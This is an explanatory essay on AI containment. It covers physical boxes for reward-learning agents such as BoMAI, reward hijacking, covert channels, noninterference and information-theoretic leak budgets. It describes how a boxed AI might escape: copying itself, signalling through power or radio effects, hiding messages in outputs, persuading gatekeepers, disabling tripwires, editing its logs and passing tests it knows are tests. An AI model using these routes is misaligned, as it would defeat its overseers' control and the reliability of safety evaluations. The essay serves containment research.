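# Confining a learning AI agent in a sealed physical box: what the boundary must guarantee

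## What is an agent in a sealed box, and what is the box meant to stop?

An AI box is a sealed enclosure around a computer that runs an AI system. People have proposed such boxes so that they can use or test a system they do not fully trust, while keeping it from affecting the outside world by any route they did not choose. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a physical version, in which a person sits with the computer in a room with one door. The computer repeatedly displays a short piece of text, and each time the person types a reply and rates the computer's text from 0 to 1. The design calls for walls that let no information out while the door is shut.

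An agent is a program that chooses what to do next based on what has happened so far. Here, each text the agent prints is an action. A person, called the operator, reads the action and enters a text in reply, called an observation, and a number, called a reward. The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It uses its record of past actions and their results to predict which actions bring reward, and it picks the ones with the highest predicted total reward.

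That total covers one episode, which is a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero reward. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent whose operator leaves after step 60 can collect a total reward of at most 60. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again. Cohen and colleagues call the design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is "myopic" because the agent chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode.

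The operator is in the room to reward the agent for good work, not to act as a safeguard. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good argument or a promising research plan, so using a human widens the range of work the agent can do. The design is intended for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one.

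### Why an agent would have a reason to get out

The operator's control of the reward makes reinforcement learning look like a safer way to direct a machine than it is. Cohen and colleagues describe the plan as building a reward signal that expresses human satisfaction, building an agent that learns to maximise it, and making sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. The last condition fails because the agent could interfere with the reward signal. In the sealed room, the operator decides on a reward and enters it through an input device, and the computer stores it as a value in memory. An agent that controlled any of these steps could keep the value at 1 regardless of how the task went.

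Researchers call this reward hijacking. In the extreme case that Cohen and colleagues consider, an agent takes over the world, neutralises everyone who might interfere, and then gives itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists. They think an agent built to maximise reward would be working correctly if it did this, and that the fault would lie in assuming that high reward always means finished work.

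An agent's temptation to seize its reward depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how long it takes, and how many steps remain. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.7 per step. An attempt to seize the reward takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability *p*. The agent then collects 1 per step if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If *N* steps still count toward the agent's total, honest work is worth 0.7*N* and the attempt is worth *p*(*N* − 100). With a million steps left, the attempt is worth more once its probability of success is slightly above 70%. With 1,000 steps left, the probability must exceed about 78%, and with fewer than about 333, honest work is worth more even if the attempt is certain to succeed. A short horizon therefore helps only against a slow takeover. If seizing the reward takes 10 steps instead of 100,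 the safe horizon shrinks from about 333 steps to about 33.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, use a thought experiment to show how a harmless task could lead to the same outcome. A very capable agent plays *Super Mario Brothers* with the score as its only objective. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which to the agent are part of how its world works. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game. An agent that did the same could set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. Some test software copies the score into a larger field before showing it to the agent, so the agent may be able to get an even higher score by breaking out of the simulated console into the computer underneath. By then it has escaped twice, multiplying its score enormously each time, and is running on a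 server. From there it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that what follows could be harmless.

The agent in that story acquires computers without being told to, because they help it raise its score, and they would help with nearly any other aim too. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on "basic AI drives". Cohen and colleagues summarise it as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, by which they mean a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. A machine set to prove theorems and one set to design medicines would both do better with more processors and worse if someone switched them off.

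The thesis is an argument about what goals imply, not a finding about any particular machine, and its defenders hedge it. Babcock and colleagues say that a wide range of motivational systems would produce these subgoals, but certainly not all. The thesis also assumes that a very intelligent system can have almost any aim. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers traced that assumption to Hume and contrasted it with a view he found in Kant, that a fully rational being would also be moral. He leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain. This uncertainty matters less for designing a box, because the box has to hold even if only some agents behave this way. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) makes roughly the same point, saying that even if the thesis is false, it serves as an upper bound on how hard containment could be.

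### The threats

These are the things a box is there to prevent:

- The agent seizes power in order to control its own reward. This can be as small as altering one memory cell or as large as removing the people who might correct it.
- It copies itself elsewhere. Babcock and colleagues mention copies on internet-connected computers and also dormant ones in firmware, the low-level software built into devices, where a copy could survive after the developers wipe the machine.
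- It acts on machines outside, by breaking into them through security flaws and using them for computing power or for some further end.
- It sends signals through physical effects that nobody meant as outputs. A program can vary its own workload so that the computer's power consumption traces a pattern, or so that the circuits give off radio interference that a receiver could pick up. It can also hide a message inside a picture that it was asked to produce.
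- It works through people. It can persuade, bargain with or threaten whoever reads its output, or lead them to do something whose significance they do not see. The action that releases an AI may look as innocent as plugging in a cable.

Cutting the network connection, which engineers call air-gapping, directly addresses the copying and the break-ins. But Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may add connections to get around a technical problem. Air-gapping also does not stop the physical signals or protect the records that developers use to judge the agent. An agent that can edit its own log files can pass a safety test even with a perfect air gap.

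Influence over people is hard to block because it travels through the one channel that the designers left open on purpose. The best-known evidence comes from role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and other people played its gatekeepers, with a financial incentive to keep it in. He talked some of them into letting him out, and others later repeated the result. Babcock and colleagues describe these trials as informal, and a game between volunteers cannot give a failure rate for trained staff, but the trials do show that someone with only human ability can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper using words alone.

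An insider can also open the box without prompting from the agent. Babcock and colleagues list an employee who releases the system for ideological reasons, and they expect a laboratory with a working prototype to attract spies.

### Where the reader sits

Boxing proposals differ in whether the person reading the AI's answers is inside or outside the box. In the older arrangement, that person stays outside. An AI boxed this way is called an oracle, a name that the *Oracle AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions.

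An oracle's answer can affect the outside world as soon as someone reads it. The reader can phone a colleague, run code from the answer, or place an order with a supplier while the agent is still running and collecting reward. If the oracle gives financial advice and its reward depends on how the markets move afterwards, it gains from any answer that moves them the right way, whether or not the answer was a good forecast. Designers have therefore tried to make the answers themselves harmless, for instance by allowing only a few yes-or-no replies.

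In BoMAI, the operator who reads the agent's output is locked in the room with it. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent will not seek power outside the room, because it selects actions only for the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then all the rewards for that episode have been given, so nothing that happens outside afterwards can raise them. In the invented example above, this would mean that a takeover of the outside world always takes more steps than the agent counts. Power inside the room could still be worth having, since the operator and the reward are both there, and the argument does not rule out the agent seeking it.

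Putting a person inside makes the box harder to build, because the walls must now block messages from the person, such as knocking, as well as from the computer. The agent's words still get out eventually, because the operator remembers them after leaving. Unlike an oracle box, which restricts what information gets out, BoMAI mainly restricts when it gets out. The design therefore depends on the agent learning an accurate model of that timing from experience.

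### How far people have trusted boxes

Most writers on the subject have doubted that confinement could hold a system much cleverer than its keepers. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of their own time, such a prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release.

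Chalmers made the case more carefully in 2010. He used the term "leakproof singularity" for the ideal of creating advanced AI in a simulated world inside a computer, from which nothing can escape. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". A useful system must affect people, if only by letting them watch it, and watching it already lets information out. A system that understood human psychology could then work out what to show people so that they would release it, perhaps by describing the diseases it could cure. Its keepers would also have to stop information from leaking in, and even the design of the simulated world would hold clues about its makers. He thought the attempt almost certainly hopeless against a system far beyond human intelligence. He still recommended virtual worlds for early and less capable systems, because they are safer than giving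 those systems bodies.

Chalmers's argument makes two claims. The first, that a useful box must leak, is very hard to dispute. The second, that any leak is enough for escape, is a less certain prediction about how much a superhuman persuader can do with whatever channel it has. Most of the later work on boxing is an attempt to make that prediction false.

In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed confining an AI by restricting its communication. He treated this as a version of the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson had posed in 1973 for ordinary programs. According to Babcock and colleagues, Yampolskiy ranked types of communication by how much information they share, proposed a protocol to keep hidden messages out of the answers, and developed the idea of safe questions. They credit him with ways to limit communication so tightly that even a superintelligent system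 could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous. Yampolskiy still expected escape to become more likely as systems grew more intelligent. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles, AIs that only answer questions, because the general problem of a superintelligence with flawed goals had proved considerably harder than expected. They found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach.

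Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed boxing as a form of "capability control", which limits what a system can do. He recommended such methods only as a supplement to work on what the system is trying to do, now usually called alignment. A box does not improve the aims of the agent inside it, so any danger from those aims remains when someone opens the box. Bostrom also suggested tripwires, monitors that shut the system down if it appears to behave dangerously. Babcock and colleagues object that an AI with full control of its hardware could remove the tripwires, and they want barriers inside the container that keep the agent from reaching them or learning how they work.

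Babcock and colleagues call containment "not a long-term solution", but they value it because developers will need to test the first AGIs, and, as they pointed out in 2016, a test of whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. A container gives developers somewhere to make mistakes while they work on better protections, such as getting a system to learn human values or to accept correction. In their 2017 guidelines, they report that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined (software that fences a program off from the rest of its computer) had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They proposed stacking several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole system.

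They also worried that nobody would use heavy containment. Their scale runs from light containment, which is about as much trouble for a developer as installing a software library, to heavy containment, which might limit the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers. A team racing rivals would probably refuse heavy containment because using it would put the team behind. I find no reply to this worry in the boxing proposals, and BoMAI would be at the heavy end because it requires a person to be locked in for every episode.

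Earlier proposals concern whether a barrier can hold an agent that is trying to get out. Cohen and colleagues instead designed BoMAI so that, with the barrier in place, the agent gains nothing from influencing the outside world. They call an agent with no such incentive "unambitious". The walls still have to work, but the agent is not supposed to have any plan for the outside world that would lead it to test them. Nor does the design rely on keeping the agent ignorant of that world, which Chalmers thought a leakproof system must do; Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists. They prove that the agent probably becomes unambitious eventually, given an assumption about how much memory certain hypotheses require. For the period before that, they offer only informal reasons for confidence, and the algorithm requires far more computation than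 any real machine could supply.

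## Why is a learner harder to confine than a fixed program?

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrusted software long before anyone proposed sealing an AI in a room. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, the customer has to give a tax program his income figures, but he does not want the program's owner to get them. The confinement problem is to run the program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson wanted a method that could confine any program, and he accepted that some programs would stop working under it.

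A service can also harm its customer by failing to do what its owner advertised. Lampson saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, which means checking in advance that it behaves as it should. Unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence of the failure, a leak usually leaves no sign that it happened.

The simplest leaks use storage. The service can write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or remember the data and hand it over the next time the owner calls. A less obvious leak works on any system that stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it. The service opens and closes a file while the owner's program keeps checking whether the file is free, with "busy" standing for 1 and "free" for 0. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the programs can pass a stream of bits without writing any data.

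Other leaks don't need storage. The owner must receive a bill, and the service can hide a few bits or tens of bits in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information. He called a path that isn't meant to carry information at all a covert channel. For example, a service can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the effect on performance. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

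Lampson's first remedy is that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but he thought this "total isolation" quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine. He therefore allowed calls to a supervisor that the customer trusts, and required any untrusted program that the service calls to be confined too. The customer decides what the service may put into the bill and the covert channels, and the supervisor enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. A less wasteful option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

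A learning agent is harder to confine than a fixed program because it is much harder to certify, it needs the memory that Lampson's first rule forbids, and it may come to use a channel that nobody designed it to use. The remedies still apply to it as much as to a tax program, because none of them depends on what the program is for. In one respect the agent is easier to confine, because Lampson's leaks need an owner outside who knows where to look, and a newly sealed agent has nobody outside who does.

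### What a certifier can do with a fixed program

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that current tools can verify a static program that plays tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. A certifier can read the code, run it on every board, and record each move and the time it took. If the slowest move takes two milliseconds, the supervisor can release every move at two milliseconds so that the timing carries no information. The move itself, a choice among nine squares, carries at most about 3.2 bits. As long as the hardware executes the code correctly, nothing the program encounters after sealing will change how it plays.

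A learner is technically a fixed program too, since its learning algorithm need not change after the box is sealed. A certifier can read the whole algorithm and prove some properties, such as that it prints only permitted characters. But the certifier cannot determine from the algorithm alone how the learner will behave, because that also depends on what it stores from data it has not yet received.

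Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, put this dependence into a formula. BoMAI starts with a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. It gives each world-model ν a starting weight *w*(ν). After a history *h* of actions, observations and rewards, the weight becomes

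*w*(ν | *h*) = *w*(ν) *P*_ν(*h*) / Σ_ν′ *w*(ν′) *P*_ν′(*h*),

where *P*_ν(*h*) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in *h*, given the actions. This is Bayes' rule: models that predicted the record well gain weight from those that predicted it badly. In an episode where BoMAI chooses its own actions, it adopts a model with the greatest weight and follows the policy that earns the most expected reward under that model. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.) The certifier has the formula and the starting weights on the day of sealing, but not *h*.

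Even a very small agent has too many possible policies to check one by one. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and four possible observations, and an episode lasts five steps. At the first step it has seen nothing, so there is one decision point. At the second step there are four, one for each possible first observation, and the next three steps have 16, 64 and 256, for a total of 341. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each decision point, so there are 2³⁴¹ policies, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁰². A computer that checked a trillion policies a second would check about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year.

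A fixed program with the same inputs and outputs follows one of those policies, and a certifier can check it completely by reading the 341 entries in its table. With a learner, the certifier does not know which table the agent will follow by the tenth episode. The learning algorithm might be able to reach only a few tables, but the data do little to limit the number. Each episode can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences of observations, so after 35 episodes there are more possible records than policies. A certifier who could prove that the algorithm turns all those records into a handful of harmless policies would not need to enumerate anything. But the more tasks a learner can master, the more policies it must be able to reach, so this proof gets harder as the agent gets more useful.

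### Inferring a world it has never seen

The operator's replies contain information about the world outside the room. A reply might mention a late train. Even if the operator avoids such remarks, his life outside the room shapes his vocabulary, his mistakes and the standards by which he gives rewards. A learner that gets better at predicting replies and rewards therefore has a reason to model whatever produces them, including the outside world.

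Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, of which BoMAI is a variant. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its world, including the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. The designers may prefer the hypothesis that reward depends on how well the agent does the task. The two hypotheses predict the same reward unless the operator misjudges the agent's work or presses the wrong key.

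As an invented example, suppose the keypress hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 999 against the other hypothesis, and at each slip it assigns the reward that arrives ten times the probability the other does. After three slips the odds are about even, and after six they are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Cohen and colleagues expect the keypress hypothesis to dominate because it is true, which would give AIXI a reason to attempt reward hijacking.

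Unlike AIXI, a practical learner has limited computing power and might never distinguish the two hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues treat BoMAI's world-model as a black box, because it need not contain any representation of the world that a person would recognise. Someone who inspected the agent after a hundred episodes might therefore be unable to tell whether it had inferred anything about the building.

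### Memory across episodes

Lampson thought the rule against memory was easy to enforce, and it is for a tax program. BoMAI breaks the rule by design, because its policy and world-models can depend on everything since the first episode. One operator's confidential remarks in episode 3 could therefore appear in the text that another operator reads in episode 9. This is the leak through memory that Lampson described, except that the information reaches another operator instead of the program's owner. A learner might also use one episode to set up the next, if its training rewarded that.

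Memory also multiplies the decision points. If the small agent above forgot everything between episodes, 341 decision points would cover every episode. If it remembers, two episodes amount to a single ten-step run with 349,525 decision points.

Babcock and colleagues say that a container should prevent information from persisting between tests, and that developers should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test. This suits a laboratory testing a prototype, but if BoMAI's operators restored the hardware after every episode, the agent would start each one knowing no more than when it was first sealed in. It would never learn the fact about timing on which its safety depends.

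One compromise is to let an agent learn for a while, freeze it, and certify the frozen version. The frozen agent is a fixed program, but usually one much bigger than a tic-tac-toe player, with too many possible inputs to test them all. The agent's keepers also have to confine a learner until they freeze it.

An agent that remembers its tests is also harder to test, because each test adds to its history and so changes the agent slightly. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AGI that knows developers are testing it will probably want to pass, even when they are testing for a property it lacks. They propose that the container make every run repeatable by drawing all randomness from a recorded seed. Developers could then replay a learner's history to study exactly how a bad action came about, but the replay would not show what the agent will do with a history it has not had.

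### Search that uses effects nobody modelled

Lampson's service leaks because somebody wrote the leak into it, but a learner can leak without anyone intending it to. The learner repeats any action that happens to raise reward, whether or not the designers knew the action could have that effect.

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a ten-by-ten corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. That corner took 1,800 bits to configure, and the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to measure intervals about a hundred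 thousand times longer than their own delays, which many people thought impossible.

A genetic algorithm designed the circuit. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored each string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. It then formed the next 50 by copying the best string unchanged and breeding the rest from the better scorers, with a few random mutations. It ran for about 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. By around generation 4,100, the output had no stray spikes left and switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the pitch changed.

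Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He held as many as he could at constant values without degrading the circuit's performance, and 32 remained. Several of those had no connected path to the output, so in an ordinary logic design they could not have affected it. Yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10 °C temperature range it had experienced during evolution, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best configuration to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

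*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that scored well by using a signal from outside the circuit. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement, and he used a genetic algorithm to search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when checked with an oscilloscope. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, although nobody had included a radio receiver among the parts. The board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, acted as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because early populations would otherwise have had nothing to improve on, and the radio signals were steady enough to earn a good score during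 the two-millisecond measurement.

Layzell had seen similar behaviour before. Some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to zero volts. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though they had good power supplies and extensive filtering.

These experiments show that a search which scores designs by measuring real hardware can use any physical effect that changes the measurement. The circuits had no aims, so they were not trying to escape. A trained agent differs from them in ways that mostly make it easier to confine.

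The genetic algorithm rewired the hardware itself, whereas training an agent on an ordinary computer changes numbers in memory. Digital chips are built so that the result of a calculation does not depend on temperature or stray radio waves, and the agent cannot turn a transistor into an aerial. But it can choose what to compute, and its computations can sometimes disturb the machine. Babcock and colleagues mention RowHammer, a hardware fault that a program can trigger through its own computation. People have used it to corrupt memory from within an interpreter for JavaScript, the language of web pages.

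Simulation further limits the physical effects a learner can discover. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could hardly have found the radio, because experimenters simulate only the effects they think relevant. When Layzell simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance he expected in the real board, they failed to oscillate. An agent that learns inside a simulator can exploit the simulator's bugs, but unlike BoMAI, which learns in the room, it gets no practice with the room's physics.

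Learning by trial and error reinforces the use of an effect only if the effect also raises the learner's reward. The circuits picked up radio waves because doing so raised their scores within milliseconds. If an agent's workload gave off a radio signal that nobody answered, its reward would stay the same and the behavior would not be reinforced. The risky effects are those that change what the operator types, or what the computer records, before the episode ends. But an agent that plans with a good enough world-model might predict a useful effect that it had never tried. Neither experiment tests this, because a genetic algorithm doesn't plan.

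### Whether containment is incomputable

The failure of inspection for learners in practice may be unavoidable. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that "total containment" is impossible in principle. Its proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

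The proof goes like this:

1. Assume that someone has written a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then carries out some definite harmful act. Running *T* is harmless, because *T* has no contact with the outside world.
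3. The new program does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs forever.
4. So the checker's answer about the new program also reveals whether *T* stops. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The checker therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

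The paper's mathematics is sound. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. The reply's main objection is that engineers need to check only the program they are about to run, and they can write it to be easy to check. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

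Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. They doubt that a superintelligence could be restricted in this way, because it would take the state of the world as its input and would have to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that, although no test can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. It is unclear whether any system built that way would be capable enough to be worth boxing.

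BoMAI does not fit CSER's suggestion very well, because its world-models are themselves programs from a very broad class. A better defence of BoMAI is that the proof concerns a different kind of containment from the one a box provides. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This requires a perfect filter, whereas a strategy that also blocks many harmless actions does not need to solve the halting problem. The crudest such strategy, never switching the machine on, needs no computation at all. The second step of the proof even assumes that one program can run another in complete isolation, which is what a box is meant to provide.

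A time limit also removes the difficulty with halting. No general method can decide whether any given program will ever stop, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. Melo and colleagues recommend such a constraint, so that the model always reaches a final state in a finite number of steps. Harm is still hard to predict under a time limit. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences whatever is possible in theory, and Alfonseca and colleagues cite a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts.

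A guarantee for one chosen design need not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. Under any of its 2³⁴¹ possible policies, the small agent sends out five choices between two actions per episode, so the choices themselves carry at most five bits, whatever the agent has learned. If the agent has no other way to send a signal, an engineer can establish that limit by examining the output device, without reading the agent's code.

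## What must the boundary guarantee?

The five-bit limit holds only if the boundary leaves the agent no other way to send a signal. Cohen and colleagues require that no information leave BoMAI's room while the door is closed. Closing the door does not guarantee this, so whoever builds the walls has to ensure it.

A builder could define the boundary's guarantee precisely in several ways. Under noninterference, nothing observable outside the room depends on what happens inside it. Under a bit budget, at most a fixed number of bits leave the room per episode. Under a causal condition, nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward in the same episode. BoMAI's safety argument needs only the causal condition, but an engineer with a microphone and a thermometer can measure only something like the bit budget, so it matters how these conditions relate.

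### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference as a definition of security for computers with several users. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates it in simple terms. For a sealed box, noninterference means that no action inside can influence what people outside see afterwards.

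The formal definition compares two runs of the same system. Let α be a sequence of actions by everyone, inside and outside, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with every inside action deleted. Let test(α, *a*) be the result that someone outside gets from observation *a* after the sequence α. The room does not interfere with the outside if, for every α and every outside observation *a*,

test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α), *a*).

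For example, suppose the agent prints a sentence, a guard outside reads the electricity meter, the operator stamps on the floor, and the guard then listens at the wall. In the purged run, the guard reads the meter and listens at the wall while nothing happens in the room. The guard must get the same two results in both runs, and this must hold for every other sequence and every other instrument. A real meter fluctuates, so for a physical room the equation must hold for the probabilities of the results.

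The definition doesn't mention files, permissions or walls. Rushby considers this an advantage over earlier definitions, which described security in terms of an access-control mechanism and gave no guidance where that mechanism was inadequate.

Nobody can test every sequence, but Goguen and Meseguer found a way to avoid that, called an unwinding theorem. In Rushby's version, the engineer sorts the system's states into groups that should look the same from outside, and then checks three conditions:

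1. Two states in the same group give the same result for every outside observation.
2. Any single action takes two states in the same group to states that again share a group.
3. An inside action never moves the system to a different group.

The full run and the purged run start in the same state. Whenever someone outside acts, the action occurs in both runs, and condition 2 keeps their states in the same group. Whenever someone inside acts, only the full run changes, and condition 3 keeps its state in the same group. So the two runs end in the same group, and by condition 1 the outside observer cannot tell them apart. This argument works for a machine whose states an engineer can describe completely, but nobody has such a description of a room with a person in it.

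Permanent noninterference would also make the box useless, because the operator could never walk out with an answer. The box needs noninterference only until the door opens. Rushby studies policies of this kind under the name "channel control". His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass so that the network can read it. Information may reach the network only through these two components. Under a definition Rushby takes from Haigh and Young, an action on the unencrypted side may influence the network only if one of the two components has acted since then. Applied to the box, the rule would let an event in the room influence the outside only if the door has opened since the event.

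Rushby adds that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Similarly, a rule about the door determines when the agent's words get out, but not which words. The rule is also easy to get wrong. Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, and argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem is too.

Anyone outside who can see the door learns something from when it opens. While it is shut, they know that the operator has not yet pressed the button. If an episode can last an hour and the operator times his exit to the nearest second, the opening time can carry up to log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8, bits. The builder could prevent this by keeping the door shut for the full hour every time, but then the operator could not leave early.

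Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that many practical systems can never fully eliminate such leaks, because reliable systems need acknowledgements. They describe a payroll system in which the pay records are secret and the hours worked are not. The main program asks the secret part to calculate the week's pay, waits for the reply "done", and then resets the hours. The secret part can send a message by varying how long it takes to reply. A filter that answers the main program immediately and blocks the real reply would close the channel. But then the main program could not know whether its request had arrived, and it might reset the hours before the secret part had used them. The people who run a box similarly need to know when an episode is over.

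### A budget of bits

Millen (1987) pointed out in *Covert Channel Capacity* that models based on noninterference show whether information flows but not how fast. Real walls pass a little heat and vibration, so a builder needs a numerical limit on how much information can escape. Cohen and colleagues accept such a limit for the physical room. They argue that the room can keep the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside world during an episode, but they don't specify X.

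For a signal buried in random noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the channel capacity:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth (the width in hertz of the band of frequencies that gets through), *S* is the average power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. Suppose a wall lets through vibrations across a band of 100 Hz, and that outside the wall the strongest signal from the room has a hundredth of the power of the background noise. Then

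*C* = 100 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 1.4 bits per second,

or about 5,200 bits an hour. At eight bits a character, that is about 650 characters, or a hundred words of English. A listener who heard nothing but noise could still recover them, given a suitable code and enough patience.

Reducing the capacity to one bit an hour requires a much lower signal-to-noise ratio, *S*/*N*. When the signal is weak, log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) is very close to 1.44 × *S*/*N*, so the capacity falls in proportion to the ratio. Cutting the capacity by a factor of 5,200 over the same bandwidth therefore requires cutting the ratio by about the same factor, to roughly two parts in a million. The builder can do this by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both.

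Adding noise works only if neither side can predict it. Millen analysed a small machine with two states, like a light that is on or off, and three users, each with a button that flips it. Suppose one user is in the room, one is outside watching the light, and the third supplies the noise. If the third user is equally likely to press an odd or an even number of times between looks, the light is on half the time whatever the user in the room does, and the channel's capacity is zero. If the chance of an odd number is 40%, about 0.03 bits can get through per look. If the watcher knows how many times the third user pressed, a full bit can get through per look.

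The same machine shows that a budget of zero bits does not guarantee noninterference. With perfectly balanced noise, no information gets through, yet the person in the room still interferes, because each press of the button changes the light. Millen proved that noninterference does guarantee zero information flow, provided that the inputs from the room are independent of everyone else's. If the person in the room could see the third user's presses, he could choose his own to set the light to whatever he liked, and the watcher could read a full bit per look without knowing anything about the noise. A builder who masks vibrations with a noise generator therefore has to hide the noise pattern from the operator as well as from listeners.

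A budget should also count only the information that crosses the wall. An operator and a guard who read the same newspaper have information in common, although none of it leaked. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes the flow of information from mere sharing, and calls the proper treatment of causes in such models "very tricky".

### Why a few bits can be too many

Capacity is the best long-run rate at which someone can send very long messages with very few errors, so it is a poor guide to short ones. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a noiseless channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is the limit of *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) as *n* grows, which is zero. Yet the channel delivers four bits perfectly in 15 ticks, and if a tick is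 one second, it delivers 11 bits within an hour. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, although it sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that.

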